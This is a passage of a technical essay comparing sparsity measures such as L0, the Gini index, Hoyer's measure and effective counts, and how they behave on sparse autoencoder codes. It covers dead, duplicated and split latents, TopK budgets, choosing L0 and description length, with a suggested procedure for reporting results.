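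The earlier claim kept appearing after the revision. *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016) describes the Gini index as the only measure with all six properties, and uses those properties to test a new index for networks. The new index satisfies four directly, fails Cloning, and satisfies Scaling only for certain settings. Diao and colleagues repeated the claim about the Gini index in 2023. By 2025, Sheng and colleagues were crediting both measures with all six properties.

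Two is still far too few. Dividing a Hill number of any finite positive order by $N$ gives another measure with all six properties. Most of these are pq-means in another form, because

$$\frac{M_1}{M_q} = \left(\frac{D_q}{N}\right)^{(q-1)/q}$$

for $q$ above 1, and a similar identity holds below 1. The exception is the Shannon count, which corresponds to the limit as $p$ and $q$ both approach 1.

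Economists already use these measures under another name. Yaish and colleagues describe the generalized entropy family, which for order $q$ other than 0 or 1 is

$$\frac{1}{q(q-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_j\left[\left(\frac{c_j}{m}\right)^{q} - 1\right],$$

where $m$ is the mean. For positive $q$, this ranks vectors exactly as $-D_q/N$ does. At $q = 1$ the family's limit is the Theil index, which equals $\ln N - H$.

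*On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) adds a family of rank-based measures. Each measure compares the running total of the entries from the smallest up with the running total from the largest down. A parameter $p$ determines how the measure combines the gaps between the two totals. The paper proves that the measures satisfy Robin Hood, Scaling, Rising Tide and Cloning, and derives Bill Gates and Babies from those four.

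As $p$ grows without bound, only the largest gap matters. For a vector with an even number of entries, this gap is the sum of the larger half of the entries minus the sum of the smaller half. A transfer between two entries in the same half can leave this gap unchanged, so the limiting measure satisfies Robin Hood only weakly, like the Hill number of infinite order.

The average of any two measures with all six properties also has all six, so we need a further requirement to narrow the choice. One candidate is decomposability, which means that we can calculate the inequality of a combined population from the inequality, mean and size of each part. Yaish and colleagues cite a 1984 theorem by Shorrocks that every scale-independent, decomposable measure belongs to the generalized entropy family, up to a change of scale that may depend on population size. The theorem doesn't determine which value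 of the family's order parameter to use. The Gini index isn't decomposable, but whether this matters depends on the application.

### Two vectors that divide the measures

The vectors $[6,2,2,2]$ and $[5,4,2,1]$ have the same length, total and number of nonzero entries, but measures with all six properties rank them differently by sparsity.

| Measure | $[6,2,2,2]$ | $[5,4,2,1]$ | Sparser vector |
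|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 4 | tie |
| Order-1/2 count | 3.73 | 3.69 | $[5,4,2,1]$ |
| Shannon count | 3.46 | 3.44 | $[5,4,2,1]$ |
| $N(1-G)$ | 3.00 | 2.83 | $[5,4,2,1]$ |
| Order-2 count | 3.00 | 3.13 | $[6,2,2,2]$ |
| Order-$\infty$ count | 2.00 | 2.40 | $[6,2,2,2]$ |
| Gini index | 0.250 | 0.292 | $[5,4,2,1]$ |
| Hoyer | 0.268 | 0.231 | $[6,2,2,2]$ |

Dividing the counts by 4 turns them into fractions and doesn't change any of the rankings. The Lorenz curves cross because the smallest two entries of $[5,4,2,1]$ sum to less than those of the other vector (3 against 4, out of a total of 12), while its smallest three sum to more (7 against 6).

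Two steps lead from the first vector to the second. The first moves one unit from the 6 to a 2, giving $[5,3,2,2]$, and makes the vector more even. The second moves one unit from a 2 to the 3, giving $[5,4,2,1]$, and makes it less even. The measures disagree about which step matters more:

- The Gini index depends on the number of ranks between the two entries. The first step is between neighbouring ranks and lowers the index by 2/48. The second spans two ranks and raises it by 4/48.
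- Hoyer's measure depends on the sum of squares, and so on the difference in size between the two entries. The first step lowers the sum from 48 to 42, and the second raises it only to 46.

The Shannon count agrees with the Gini index here because it gives more weight than the order-2 count to changes among small entries. The Hill numbers switch from one ranking to the other at an order of about 1.17. The pq-mean can also give either ranking. It ranks $[5,4,2,1]$ as sparser with $p = 1/2$ and $q = 1$, and $[6,2,2,2]$ as sparser with $p = 1$ and $q = 2$.

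For the latter setting, Sheng and colleagues show that the pq-mean is half the squared distance between the vector and the vector of equal entries, after scaling both to length 1. The angle between the two vectors is 30° for $[6,2,2,2]$ and 27.8° for $[5,4,2,1]$, so $[6,2,2,2]$ is further from having equal entries.

Both rankings are valid. The order-2 count is preferable when the dominant entry matters most, while the Shannon count and the Gini index are better for judging how quickly the smaller entries decrease.

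### Splitting an entry

All these measures take the list of entries as given. Yaish and colleagues ask what happens when one person can appear as several. For example, critics have cited Bitcoin's measured Gini index of 0.88 as evidence of extreme inequality, but one owner can hold many addresses. Yaish and colleagues call a measure Sybil-proof if people can't change its value by dividing their money among false identities.

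No Sybil-proof measure satisfies strict Robin Hood. A person with 10 can split it into $[9,1]$ or $[6,4]$, so a Sybil-proof measure must give both the same score. But moving 3 from the 9 to the 1 turns $[9,1]$ into $[6,4]$, and strict Robin Hood requires the score to fall.

Yaish and colleagues prove that a Sybil-proof measure can depend only on the total. If it also satisfies Scaling or Cloning, it must give every vector the same score. In the table of verdicts, only −L1 is Sybil-proof, because it doesn't depend on how the total is distributed. The number of zeros isn't Sybil-proof because it changes when someone opens an empty account, although splitting an entry into two nonzero parts leaves it unchanged.

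The other measures respond to a split in different ways. The table starts from $[8,2]$ and halves one entry at a time.

| Measure | $[8,2]$ | Halving the 8: $[4,4,2]$ | Halving the 2: $[8,1,1]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| L0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Shannon count | 1.65 | 2.87 | 1.89 |
| Order-2 count | 1.47 | 2.78 | 1.52 |
| $N(1-G)$ | 1.40 | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| Gini index | 0.300 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
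| pq-mean, $p=1$, $q=2$ | 0.143 | 0.038 | 0.289 |
| Hoyer | 0.487 | 0.089 | 0.685 |

Splitting an entry is the same as appending a zero and then transferring part of the entry to it. Appending a zero doesn't change an effective count, and the transfer raises the count, so a split always makes the vector less sparse by the four counts in the table. Splitting a small entry raises the counts only slightly, except for L0, which always rises by 1.

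For the fraction forms, the added zero raises sparsity and the transfer lowers it, so the result depends on which effect is larger. Splitting an entry into parts $a$ and $b$ raises the pq-mean with $p=1$ and $q=2$ exactly when

$$2ab < \frac{\sum_j c_j^2}{N+1},$$

where the sum and $N$ refer to the vector before the split. For $[8,2]$ the right side is 22.7. Halving the 2 makes the left side 2, so the score rises, while halving the 8 makes it 32, so the score falls. In a long vector, halving an entry makes the vector look sparser if the entry is less than about 1.4 times the root mean square of all the entries, zeros included.

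## Applying the measures to sparse autoencoder codes

Several changes to an SAE's dictionary alter the code for a token without altering the reconstruction. A person reading the code would want a sparsity score to stay the same under most of them. L0 does, but Hoyer's measure and the Gini index change under some that don't matter to the reader.

### Five changes to one dictionary

Suppose an SAE has four latents, each with a direction of length 1, and its code for some token is $[0,1,3,5]$. We can change the dictionary in five ways:

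1. Double every activation and halve every direction.
2. Multiply the last latent's activation by 4 and divide its direction by 4.
3. Add four dead latents.
4. Replace every latent with two copies that have the same direction and half the activation each.
5. Split the last latent into two that never fire together. If the original responded to punctuation, for example, one of the new latents might respond to commas and the other to all other marks.

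The reconstruction stays the same in every case, provided that the two latents in the fifth case keep the original direction.

| Change | Code | L0 | L1 | Hoyer | Gini | Shannon count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $[0,1,3,5]$ | 3 | 9 | 0.479 | 0.472 | 2.55 |
| All latents rescaled | $[0,2,6,10]$ | 3 | 18 | 0.479 | 0.472 | 2.55 |
| One latent rescaled | $[0,1,3,20]$ | 3 | 24 | 0.815 | 0.646 | 1.72 |
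| Four dead latents added | $[0,0,0,0,0,1,3,5]$ | 3 | 9 | 0.715 | 0.736 | 2.55 |
| Every latent duplicated | $[0,0,0.5,0.5,1.5,1.5,2.5,2.5]$ | 6 | 9 | 0.370 | 0.472 | 5.10 |
| One latent split | $[0,0,1,3,5]$ | 3 | 9 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 2.55 |

Neither rescaling matters to the reader, since each latent still adds the same vector to the reconstruction. Dead latents add nothing for the reader to interpret. Duplication raises the number of active latents to read from three to six, although the second copy of each adds no information. The split keeps the number at three but gives one latent a narrower meaning.

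A score for the amount of reading should therefore change only when we duplicate the latents. L0 is the only measure in the table that behaves this way. The Shannon count also changes when we rescale a single latent, but otherwise behaves correctly. L1 changes only under the two rescalings.

### Rescaling a single latent

The Scaling property applies only when the whole vector is multiplied by one number, so it doesn't protect against the second change. The Bill Gates property adds to the problem because it requires $[0,1,3,20]$ to count as sparser than $[0,1,3,5]$.

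*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that the training error does not rule out such rescaling. We could give the code in the example any Shannon count above 1 and up to 3 by choosing a different constant for each latent. L0 would not change, because multiplying a nonzero number by a positive constant never produces zero.

The remedy is to multiply each activation by the length of its direction before scoring:

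$$g_j = f_j\,\|d_j\|_2,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$. In the example, the rescaled latent has an activation of 20 and a direction of length 0.25, so $g_j$ is 5 and the original code returns.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024) build this correction into the SAEs in *Llama Scope*. They trained 256 SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B without fixing the lengths of the directions, then divided each direction by its length and multiplied the latent's encoder weights and bias by that length. In a JumpReLU SAE, the latent's threshold must also be multiplied by this length. McDougall and colleagues instead reset every direction to length 1 after each training step, so their codes need no correction.

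A TopK SAE needs the correction earlier, when it selects which latents to keep. If the selection compares raw activations, rescaling one latent can change which latents are kept. For instance, multiplying the 1 in $[0,1,3,5]$ by 10 would move its latent from third place to first. The Llama Scope SAEs therefore rank latents by activation times direction length. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) does the same for latents that each write to several layers, using the combined length of each latent's directions.

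*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends recording how each SAE normalises its decoder, because the normalisation changes the scale of the activations. Every measure in the table except L0 requires this information.

Uniform rescaling also happens in practice. McDougall and colleagues divide the language model's activations by a fixed number before training the SAE, because typical activation size can differ between layers by several orders of magnitude, and then undo the rescaling in the finished SAE. An L1 score would depend on whether they had undone it, and would also differ between layers because some have larger activations. Measures with the Scaling property avoid both problems.

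### Dead latents

Dead latents are a training failure, but they can make an SAE look sparser. Deleting all of them would leave every reconstruction unchanged, yet it would lower the SAE's score on any measure that satisfies the Babies property. It would also lower the Hoyer score of every code with more than one active latent.

Published rates of dead latents range from almost none to almost all. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), SAEs with 16,384 latents had at most three dead ones at any recorded checkpoint. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead without countermeasures, but only 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents. For that SAE, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. They also cite an SAE trained on Anthropic's Claude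 3 Sonnet in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports the most extreme case, in which only 50 of 4,096 latents ever activated, and cautions that this could reflect a compact code, repetitive data or a failure of training. A code with ten equal activations would score 0.966 on Hoyer's measure over all 4,096 latents, but 0.644 over the 50 that activated.

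Wider dictionaries often leave a larger share of their latents unused. *ELROND* (2026) trained SAEs of six widths on the same 50,000 gradients from an image generator, each with 32 active latents per input, and counted the latents that were ever active. The last two columns of the table give the Hoyer score of a code with 32 equal activations, first over the whole dictionary and then over only the used latents.

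| Width | Latents ever used | Share used | Hoyer, whole dictionary | Hoyer, used latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% | 0.948 | 0.916 |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% | 0.982 | 0.951 |

Leaving out the unused latents removes only part of the rise, because the wider dictionaries also have more live latents.

The share of latents that are dead also depends on the sparsity level and the data. In *SynthSAEBench*, dead latents became more common at an L0 of 15 in two SAE designs, even though training included a loss term meant to revive them. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained TopK SAEs on synthetic activations and found that a measure of outliers in those activations predicted the death rate at every width and $k$ tested. Two SAEs with the same design and L0 may therefore have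 different death rates because they were trained on activations from different layers.

The share of latents counted as dead also depends on how many tokens are checked. A latent that fires on one token in a million has about a 90% chance of never firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens, but almost no chance of never firing in 10 million. Llama Scope uses the smaller sample and accepts about 10% inactive latents as a guideline, while Gao and colleagues use the larger one, so their 7% is not comparable with Llama Scope's 10%. *SynthSAEBench* reports that many of its apparently dead latents still fire occasionally, but too rarely for the test to detect.

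### Duplicated latents

Under the Cloning property, a measure must stay the same when the whole dictionary is duplicated, so the Gini index stays at 0.472 while the number of active latents doubles. This makes the index useful for measuring how evenly activation is distributed, but it doesn't reflect the extra work for a reader who has twice as many active latents to examine.

SAE training somewhat discourages duplicate latents. Zhang and Wang point out that two latents with nearly the same encoder weights fire on the same inputs with the same strength. Replacing them with one latent whose direction is the sum of the two preserves the reconstruction and lowers the sparsity penalty.

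Merging two latents that fire together always lowers L0. Whether it lowers L1 depends on their directions, once the lengths of those directions are fixed. Suppose both latents have activation $f$, with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1. Their combined L1 is $2f$. The merged latent, rescaled to a direction of length 1, has activation $f\,\|d_1 + d_2\|$, which is also $2f$ if the two directions are identical. L1 therefore gives no incentive to remove exact duplicates, which is why duplicating every latent left it at 9 in the first table.

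Real dictionaries are more likely to duplicate some latents than all of them, which Cloning does not cover. In $[0,1,3,5]$, duplicating only the latent at 5 gives $[0,1,3,2.5,2.5]$ and lowers the Gini index from 0.472 to 0.333. Duplicating only the latent at 1 gives $[0,0.5,0.5,3,5]$ and raises it to 0.556. The Shannon count rises in both cases, to 3.75 and 2.76. That is at least the right direction, because someone reading the latents has one more to read.

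L0 also doesn't reveal duplicates in a TopK SAE. With $k = 50$, a fully duplicated dictionary still has 50 active latents per token, but they represent at most 25 distinct directions. To find the duplicates, we have to compare the latents' directions, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. We can then sum the activations of latents with nearly identical directions and compute L0 or an effective count on the merged code.

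Duplicates can also inflate consistency scores, according to *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which measures whether separate training runs find the same dictionary. Removing a penalty on similar directions raised this score but also produced many more duplicates. The paper therefore also reports the share of the dictionary that is usable, leaving out dead and duplicated entries.

### Split latents

A split latent and a dead latent look the same in the code for a single token. In the first table, splitting one latent adds one zero because only one of the two new latents fires. Splitting all four latents this way would give a code with the same entries as the code with four dead latents, so any measure computed on one token at a time would give both the same score. The difference appears only in the columns, where a dead latent is zero on every token, while each half of a split latent fires on some of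 them.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting essentially as a broad latent in a small SAE corresponding to several specific latents in a larger SAE, which together cover roughly the same inputs and hardly overlap. A clean split leaves mean L0 unchanged. For example, two latents that each fire on 0.5% of tokens might replace one that fired on 1%.

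Larger SAEs do more than split latents cleanly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested this by moving latents between SAEs of different widths, including eight trained on GPT-2 Small with widths from 768 to 98,304. The researchers sorted the larger SAE's latents by how closely their directions matched any direction in the smaller one. Latents without a close match generally add new information, so the researchers inserted them into the smaller SAE, which raised L0. The others mostly represent information the smaller SAE already has, so the researchers swapped them in for their counterparts there. On average these swaps lowered L0, and reconstruction improved. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represent something new when the width doubles.

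Since a clean split leaves L0 unchanged, the drop suggests that some latents in the larger SAE combine several from the smaller one. The paper illustrates this with coloured shapes. A small SAE could have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and would use two of them for a blue square. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination, and would use only one. If the two activations in the small SAE are equal, the scores change as follows:

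| Dictionary | Active latents | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six latents for separate colours and shapes | 2 | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Nine latents for combinations | 1 | 1 | 0.889 |

All three measures rate the second code as sparser. The reader has fewer latents to look at, but has to learn nine meanings instead of six and can no longer find all blue objects with one latent.

Absorption has a similar effect. A latent for female names may stop firing on "Lily" once the dictionary has a separate latent for that name. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a model with two latents, that L1 and TopK objectives favour both splitting and absorption when reconstruction is equally good. Suppose two perpendicular latents have activations of 3 and 4. A single latent in the combined direction needs an activation of only 5, so L1 falls from 7 to 5 and L0 from 2 to 1. After absorption, a sparser code can mislead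 because the general latent may be inactive even though its feature is present.

### Scores at real widths

Real SAEs are thousands of times wider than the example, which makes fraction forms hard to interpret. All activations in the next table are equal, so L0 and every effective count give the number in the second column.

| Width | Active latents | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 50 | 0.952 | 0.9969 |
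| 16,384 | 25 | 0.969 | 0.9985 |
| 32,768 | 100 | 0.950 | 0.9969 |
| 131,072 | 50 | 0.983 | 0.9996 |
| 1,048,576 | 50 | 0.994 | 0.99995 |

At the smallest width, halving the number of active latents from 50 to 25 raises Hoyer's measure from 0.952 to 0.969. Making the dictionary eight times wider while keeping 50 latents active raises it more, from 0.952 to 0.983. Reaching 0.983 at the original width would require cutting the active latents to about 10. The wider SAE could activate about 333 latents per token and still score 0.952.

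The third row uses the code from the first, with every latent duplicated. Hoyer's measure fails Cloning, but here it changes by only 0.002, so for a code of this size it is almost as insensitive to duplicates as the Gini index.

Researchers regularly choose between sparse autoencoders of different widths. Llama Scope offers widths of about 32,000 and 128,000, both trained with $k = 50$. The page for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* generally recommends a width of 64k or 256k and a target L0 between 30 and 60. For a code with 50 equal nonzero activations, moving from 64k to 256k raises the Hoyer score from 0.976 to 0.988.

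The scores fall in a narrower range as SAEs grow. The SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which OpenAI researchers trained on GPT-4o's base model, has 2.1 million latents, with 64 active per token. If the active latents all had equal activations, its codes would score 0.995 on Hoyer's measure, and ten times as many active latents would give 0.983.

### What a fixed TopK budget hides

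In a TopK SAE, the choice of $k$ mostly determines L0, but SAEs with the same $k$ can distribute their activation very differently.

In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three image models. For some of the SAEs, they added a penalty on L1/L2, computed before the selection step. Since the square of this ratio is the order-2 count, the penalty pushes each code toward fewer effective latents. On CLIP, with $k = 64$, the penalty made the largest activation substantially higher and the others fall off faster. The variance explained barely changed (0.824 without the penalty and 0.826 with it), so the two SAEs would be almost indistinguishable on a plot of reconstruction against L0.

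When Jacquier and colleagues kept fewer than $k$ latents at test time, the SAEs with the ratio penalty reconstructed better than the ordinary ones. A simple classifier could also identify the contents of an image from fewer of their latents than it needed from the ordinary SAEs.

The penalty can increase the number of dead latents. Latents that are never selected get no training signal from the reconstruction, so a penalty on them can only push them toward zero. Jacquier and colleagues therefore apply it only to latents selected at least once in the current batch. In one configuration, removing this restriction raised the number of dead latents from 9 to 2,052, a quarter of the dictionary.

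L0 may also be lower than $k$. Gao and colleagues report that the $k$ largest encoder outputs are almost always positive for reasonable values of $k$. But Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that the $k$-th largest output was often negative as $k$ grew. Their SAEs then set it to zero, leaving fewer than $k$ active latents. Measuring L0 on the evaluation data avoids assuming which case applies.

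Huang and colleagues also show that the choice of latents can be fragile even when their number is fixed. On GPT-2, the last selected latent scored less than 0.01 above the first rejected one on 10% of examples at $k = 32$ and on 54% at $k = 128$, while the width made almost no difference. Some increase is expected, since scores lie closer together further down the ranking, but the narrower margins affected which latents a reader would see. When the researchers paraphrased a text, rare latents that had been active stayed active 64.5% of the time at $k = 32$ and only 49.7% at $k = 128$.

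A fixed $k$ also gives simple and complex inputs the same number of latents. *AdaptiveK* (2025) instead estimates how complex each text is and sets $k$ accordingly. For an ordinary TopK SAE, an effective count can at least show whether some tokens rely on a few strong latents while others use all $k$.

Some SAEs trained with TopK use a different rule to select active latents after training. The Llama Scope SAEs, for example, switch to a fixed threshold that gives 50 active latents per token on average (an L0 of 50). When He and colleagues tested them on texts about eight times longer than those used in training, L0 rose to 55.

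### Codes with no active latents

If no latent is active, L0 and L1 are zero, but Hoyer's measure, the Gini index and the entropy counts are undefined because they divide zero by zero. An SAE with a threshold can produce such empty codes, since all latents may fall below the threshold. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports the share of inputs with empty codes alongside L0, and that share is zero at the selected checkpoints.

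These measures are discontinuous at the empty code, whatever value we assign to it. For example, the Hoyer score satisfies Scaling, so it stays at 0.479 as we shrink $[0,1,3,5]$ toward zero and at 1 as we shrink $[0,0,0,5]$, and no single value at zero can match both.

Adding a tiny constant to the denominator prevents division by zero but gives empty codes arbitrary scores. With the constant added to L2, Hoyer's measure gives an empty code a score of $\sqrt{N}/(\sqrt{N}-1)$, which is above its usual maximum of 1. For the Gini index, the score depends on which of two otherwise equivalent formulas we use. An empty code would score 1 with the version in Duhme and colleagues, which subtracts a weighted sum from 1, and 0 with the version in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, which divides a weighted sum by the total.

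The natural convention is to give an empty code an effective count of zero, because it has no activations. Leaving empty codes out of the average can make the mean effective count exceed the mean L0, even though an effective count can never exceed L0 on any single token. For example, if 90 tokens have ten equal activations each and another 10 tokens have none, the mean L0 over all 100 tokens is 9, but the mean effective count over the nonempty codes is 10.

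### Counts and fractions

A count is the better choice for someone who has to inspect the active latents, because the number of latents to read does not depend on how many others the dictionary contains. The count can be L0, an effective count, or one of the simpler 75% and 95% counts.

Fraction forms are also useful because they show how much of the dictionary's capacity a typical token uses. At a fixed width, dividing a count by $N$ does not change any ranking. Mean L0 divided by $N$ equals the average firing frequency of a latent, which for the Llama Scope SAEs is about 0.15% at the smaller width and 0.04% at the larger one. This difference is informative about how specialised the latents are, and L0 alone does not show it.

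For this purpose, the number of live latents (those that ever fire) is a better denominator than the full width. In *ELROND*, as the width grows from 2,048 to 65,536, the share of the dictionary active on each input falls 32-fold, from 1.6% to 0.05%. The share of live latents active on each input falls only about sixfold, from 2.1% to 0.35%, because most of the added latents never fire.

Another possible denominator is the number of entries in the model's activation vector. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches this number. Their GPT-2 Small SAEs did worse on two measures of latent quality at an L0 of 512, which is two thirds of that model's 768 entries. Unlike the width, this denominator does not change when someone adds dead or duplicate latents.

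Neither the number nor the fraction of active latents is enough for a fair comparison between dictionaries of different widths. Gao and colleagues observe that a wider dictionary can more easily reach a lower reconstruction error at the same $k$ because it has more latents to choose from. The count does not adjust for this advantage, and the fraction scores the wider dictionary as sparser. Description length is one attempt to account for the advantage, since it also includes the bits needed to identify the active latents.

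### A reporting procedure

The following steps avoid most of these problems:

1. Multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction, or confirm that all directions have length 1.
2. State the width, the number of live latents and the number of tokens used to identify them. Use the same tokens for every SAE in the comparison. Give the number of near-duplicates and the cosine similarity that defines them.
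3. Measure L0 on the evaluation data, even for a TopK SAE. Report its mean and spread, along with the share of empty codes.
4. Compute the Shannon or order-2 count for each token, using zero for empty codes, and then average the counts. Averaging entropies first gives a different answer. For two tokens with counts of 10 and 90, the mean count is 50, but the exponential of the mean entropy is 30. State whether the shares come from activations or squared activations.
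5. Compare reconstruction at similar L0. If the designs define an active latent differently, similar reconstruction is a better basis for comparison. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, recommend this over matching widths for their SAEs, whose latents have a whole map of activations instead of a single number.
6. Add a fraction form if the question concerns capacity, and give the count and the denominator separately.

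For autoencoders whose codes have no exact zeros, such as the bilinear ones, L0 is uninformative and the effective count has to replace it. For the rest, L0 and the width are the minimum to report, because a Gini index of 0.997 alone could come from 50 equally active latents out of 16,384 or from 400 out of 131,072.

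## Whether a better sparsity score means a better dictionary

The six properties concern only a vector's entries, not how well a code reconstructs its activation vector or whether each latent matches a real feature of the model. An SAE that gave every token the same one-hot code would get the best possible score from most of the measures, but its codes would contain no information about the tokens. Researchers avoid this by also requiring good reconstruction, but experiments with known features show that sparsity and reconstruction together can still favor the wrong dictionary.

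### A wrong dictionary with a lower error

*Sparse but Wrong* trains SAEs on synthetic activations that are sums of known features, which makes it possible to compare each latent with the true features. The main toy model has 50 features with perpendicular directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature fires on between 5% and 34.5% of inputs, and random correlations make some pairs of features fire together more or less often than chance. An average input contains 11 features, which the paper calls the true L0.

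The researchers trained SAEs with 50 latents and an L0 of 5, 11 or 18. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly. At 18, it mixed some features together but still learned many correctly. At 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most common features were the worst.

They then built a correct SAE by hand from the true directions, also limited to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 inputs was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the wrong SAE. The correct SAE has to leave out about six features on an average input, and each omitted feature adds its full contribution to the error. A latent that combines features that often fire together can partly reconstruct several of them at once. On the usual plot of reconstruction against L0, the correct dictionary therefore looks worse whenever L0 is below 11.

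The paper's proof starts from a case with two features, which we can write in terms of an angle. Suppose the features are perpendicular and have strength 1, and the SAE has two latents but can activate only one at a time. One latent points along the second feature. The other starts at the first feature and rotates toward the second by an angle $\theta$. If $P_1$ is the probability that only the first feature is present and $P_{12}$ the probability that both are, the expected error is

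$$P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

Near $\theta = 0$ the first term hardly changes, but the second falls immediately. A small rotation away from the correct direction therefore lowers the error if the two features sometimes fire together. With $P_1 = 0.2$ and $P_{12} = 0.1$, the error falls from 0.1 at $\theta = 0$ to a minimum of 0.059 at 22.5°.

The same thing happens in training. In a smaller model with five features and a true L0 of 2, the researchers initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. When four of the features were positively correlated with the fifth, each of their latents acquired a component of it. The component was negative when the correlations were negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could therefore contain a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

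Correcting L0 later may not fix the wrong features an SAE has already learned. In the model with 50 features, an SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

### Looking for a suitable L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes training SAEs at several values of L0 and computing the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary directions. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so this average should be lowest when latents mix features least. In the toy model, it was lowest at an L0 of 11.

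A second indicator also uses the inputs. It projects each input onto all the dictionary directions, sorts the projections from largest to smallest, and takes one about halfway down the list. Most latents should have nothing to do with a given input, so a large projection at that position suggests that the latents contain pieces of unrelated features.

The researchers used more than 100 tasks to compare the second indicator with sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can recognize a concept from only a few latents. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, classifiers with 16 latents did best at an L0 of around 200, and the indicator rose sharply below that. A layer of Llama-3.2-1b gave a similar result, and on layer 12 of Gemma the indicator was lowest at an L0 of 200–250 for BatchTopK SAEs. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would be too low by this standard. Karvonen and colleagues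 recommend an L0 of 20 to 200, so only the top of their range is close to these values.

This evidence is weaker than the toy model's because it is only that two indirect measures agree. On layer 5 of Gemma, the indicator was nearly flat above an L0 of 200 and its minimum fell in that region, so it could be used to rule out low L0 values but not to identify the best one. There may not be a single best value. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, perhaps because L0 was too high for some and too low for others.

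### A larger test with known features

*SynthSAEBench* makes the synthetic data more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions overlap. Many of the features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can fire only if a more general one does. The true L0 is 34. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because researchers expect a language model to have more features than a real dictionary has latents.

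The researchers trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45 and treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that occur when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. Raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision, so SAEs with an L0 below the true value missed more appearances of their features, and those with a higher L0 produced more false alarms.

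Setting L0 to 34 did not solve the problem. The best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) at any L0 was about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974. The paper describes an L0 of 25 as a good setting for most of the SAEs. A value below 34 makes sense, since 4,096 latents can't represent all the features that are present. So even if we knew a language model's true L0, we would not know the best L0 for a narrower dictionary.

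The types of SAE also ranked differently on reconstruction and on latent quality:

- Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time picking the direction that best matches what is still unexplained. They explained the most variance, but their latents were poor detectors.
- Matryoshka SAEs require the first 128 latents to reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first 512, and so on. They explained relatively little variance but had the best detectors.

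Comparing reconstruction at equal L0 would therefore favor Matching Pursuit. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions to make the features overlap more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained even more variance, but their latents matched the true features less well. The SAEs were using accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction.

Some features in real models may not be single directions, and their correlations and hierarchies may differ from those of the synthetic features in *SynthSAEBench*. But the synthetic features are the kind SAEs are designed to find, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to do better on a real model.

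### Description length

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing the SAE whose codes take the fewest bits to send. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the decoder. The sender transmits the code for each token, and the receiver uses it to reconstruct the activation vector. The description length is the average number of bits per token. The decoder also takes bits to send, but it is sent only once, so it adds a negligible number of bits per token when there is enough data.

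The procedure has four steps:

1. Set a maximum for the reconstruction error or for the harm to the language model's predictions.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and L0 values that stay within this limit.
3. Round the activations as coarsely as the limit allows.
4. Calculate the bits needed for each SAE's codes and choose the SAE that needs the fewest.

A simple upper bound for a dictionary of width $N$ is

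$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 N),$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for each activation's size and $\log_2 N$ is the number needed to say which latent it belongs to. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation vector at the same precision would take 5,376.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, giving an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate its description length as 13,993 bits, but they multiply two terms in the formula that should be added. The correct figure is 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs.

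The bound overstates the cost of identifying the active latents, because their order doesn't matter. Choosing $k$ latents out of $N$ takes $\log_2 \binom{N}{k}$ bits:

| Dictionary | Active latents | Bits to name them |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 latents | 50 | 486 |
| 131,072 latents | 50 | 636 |
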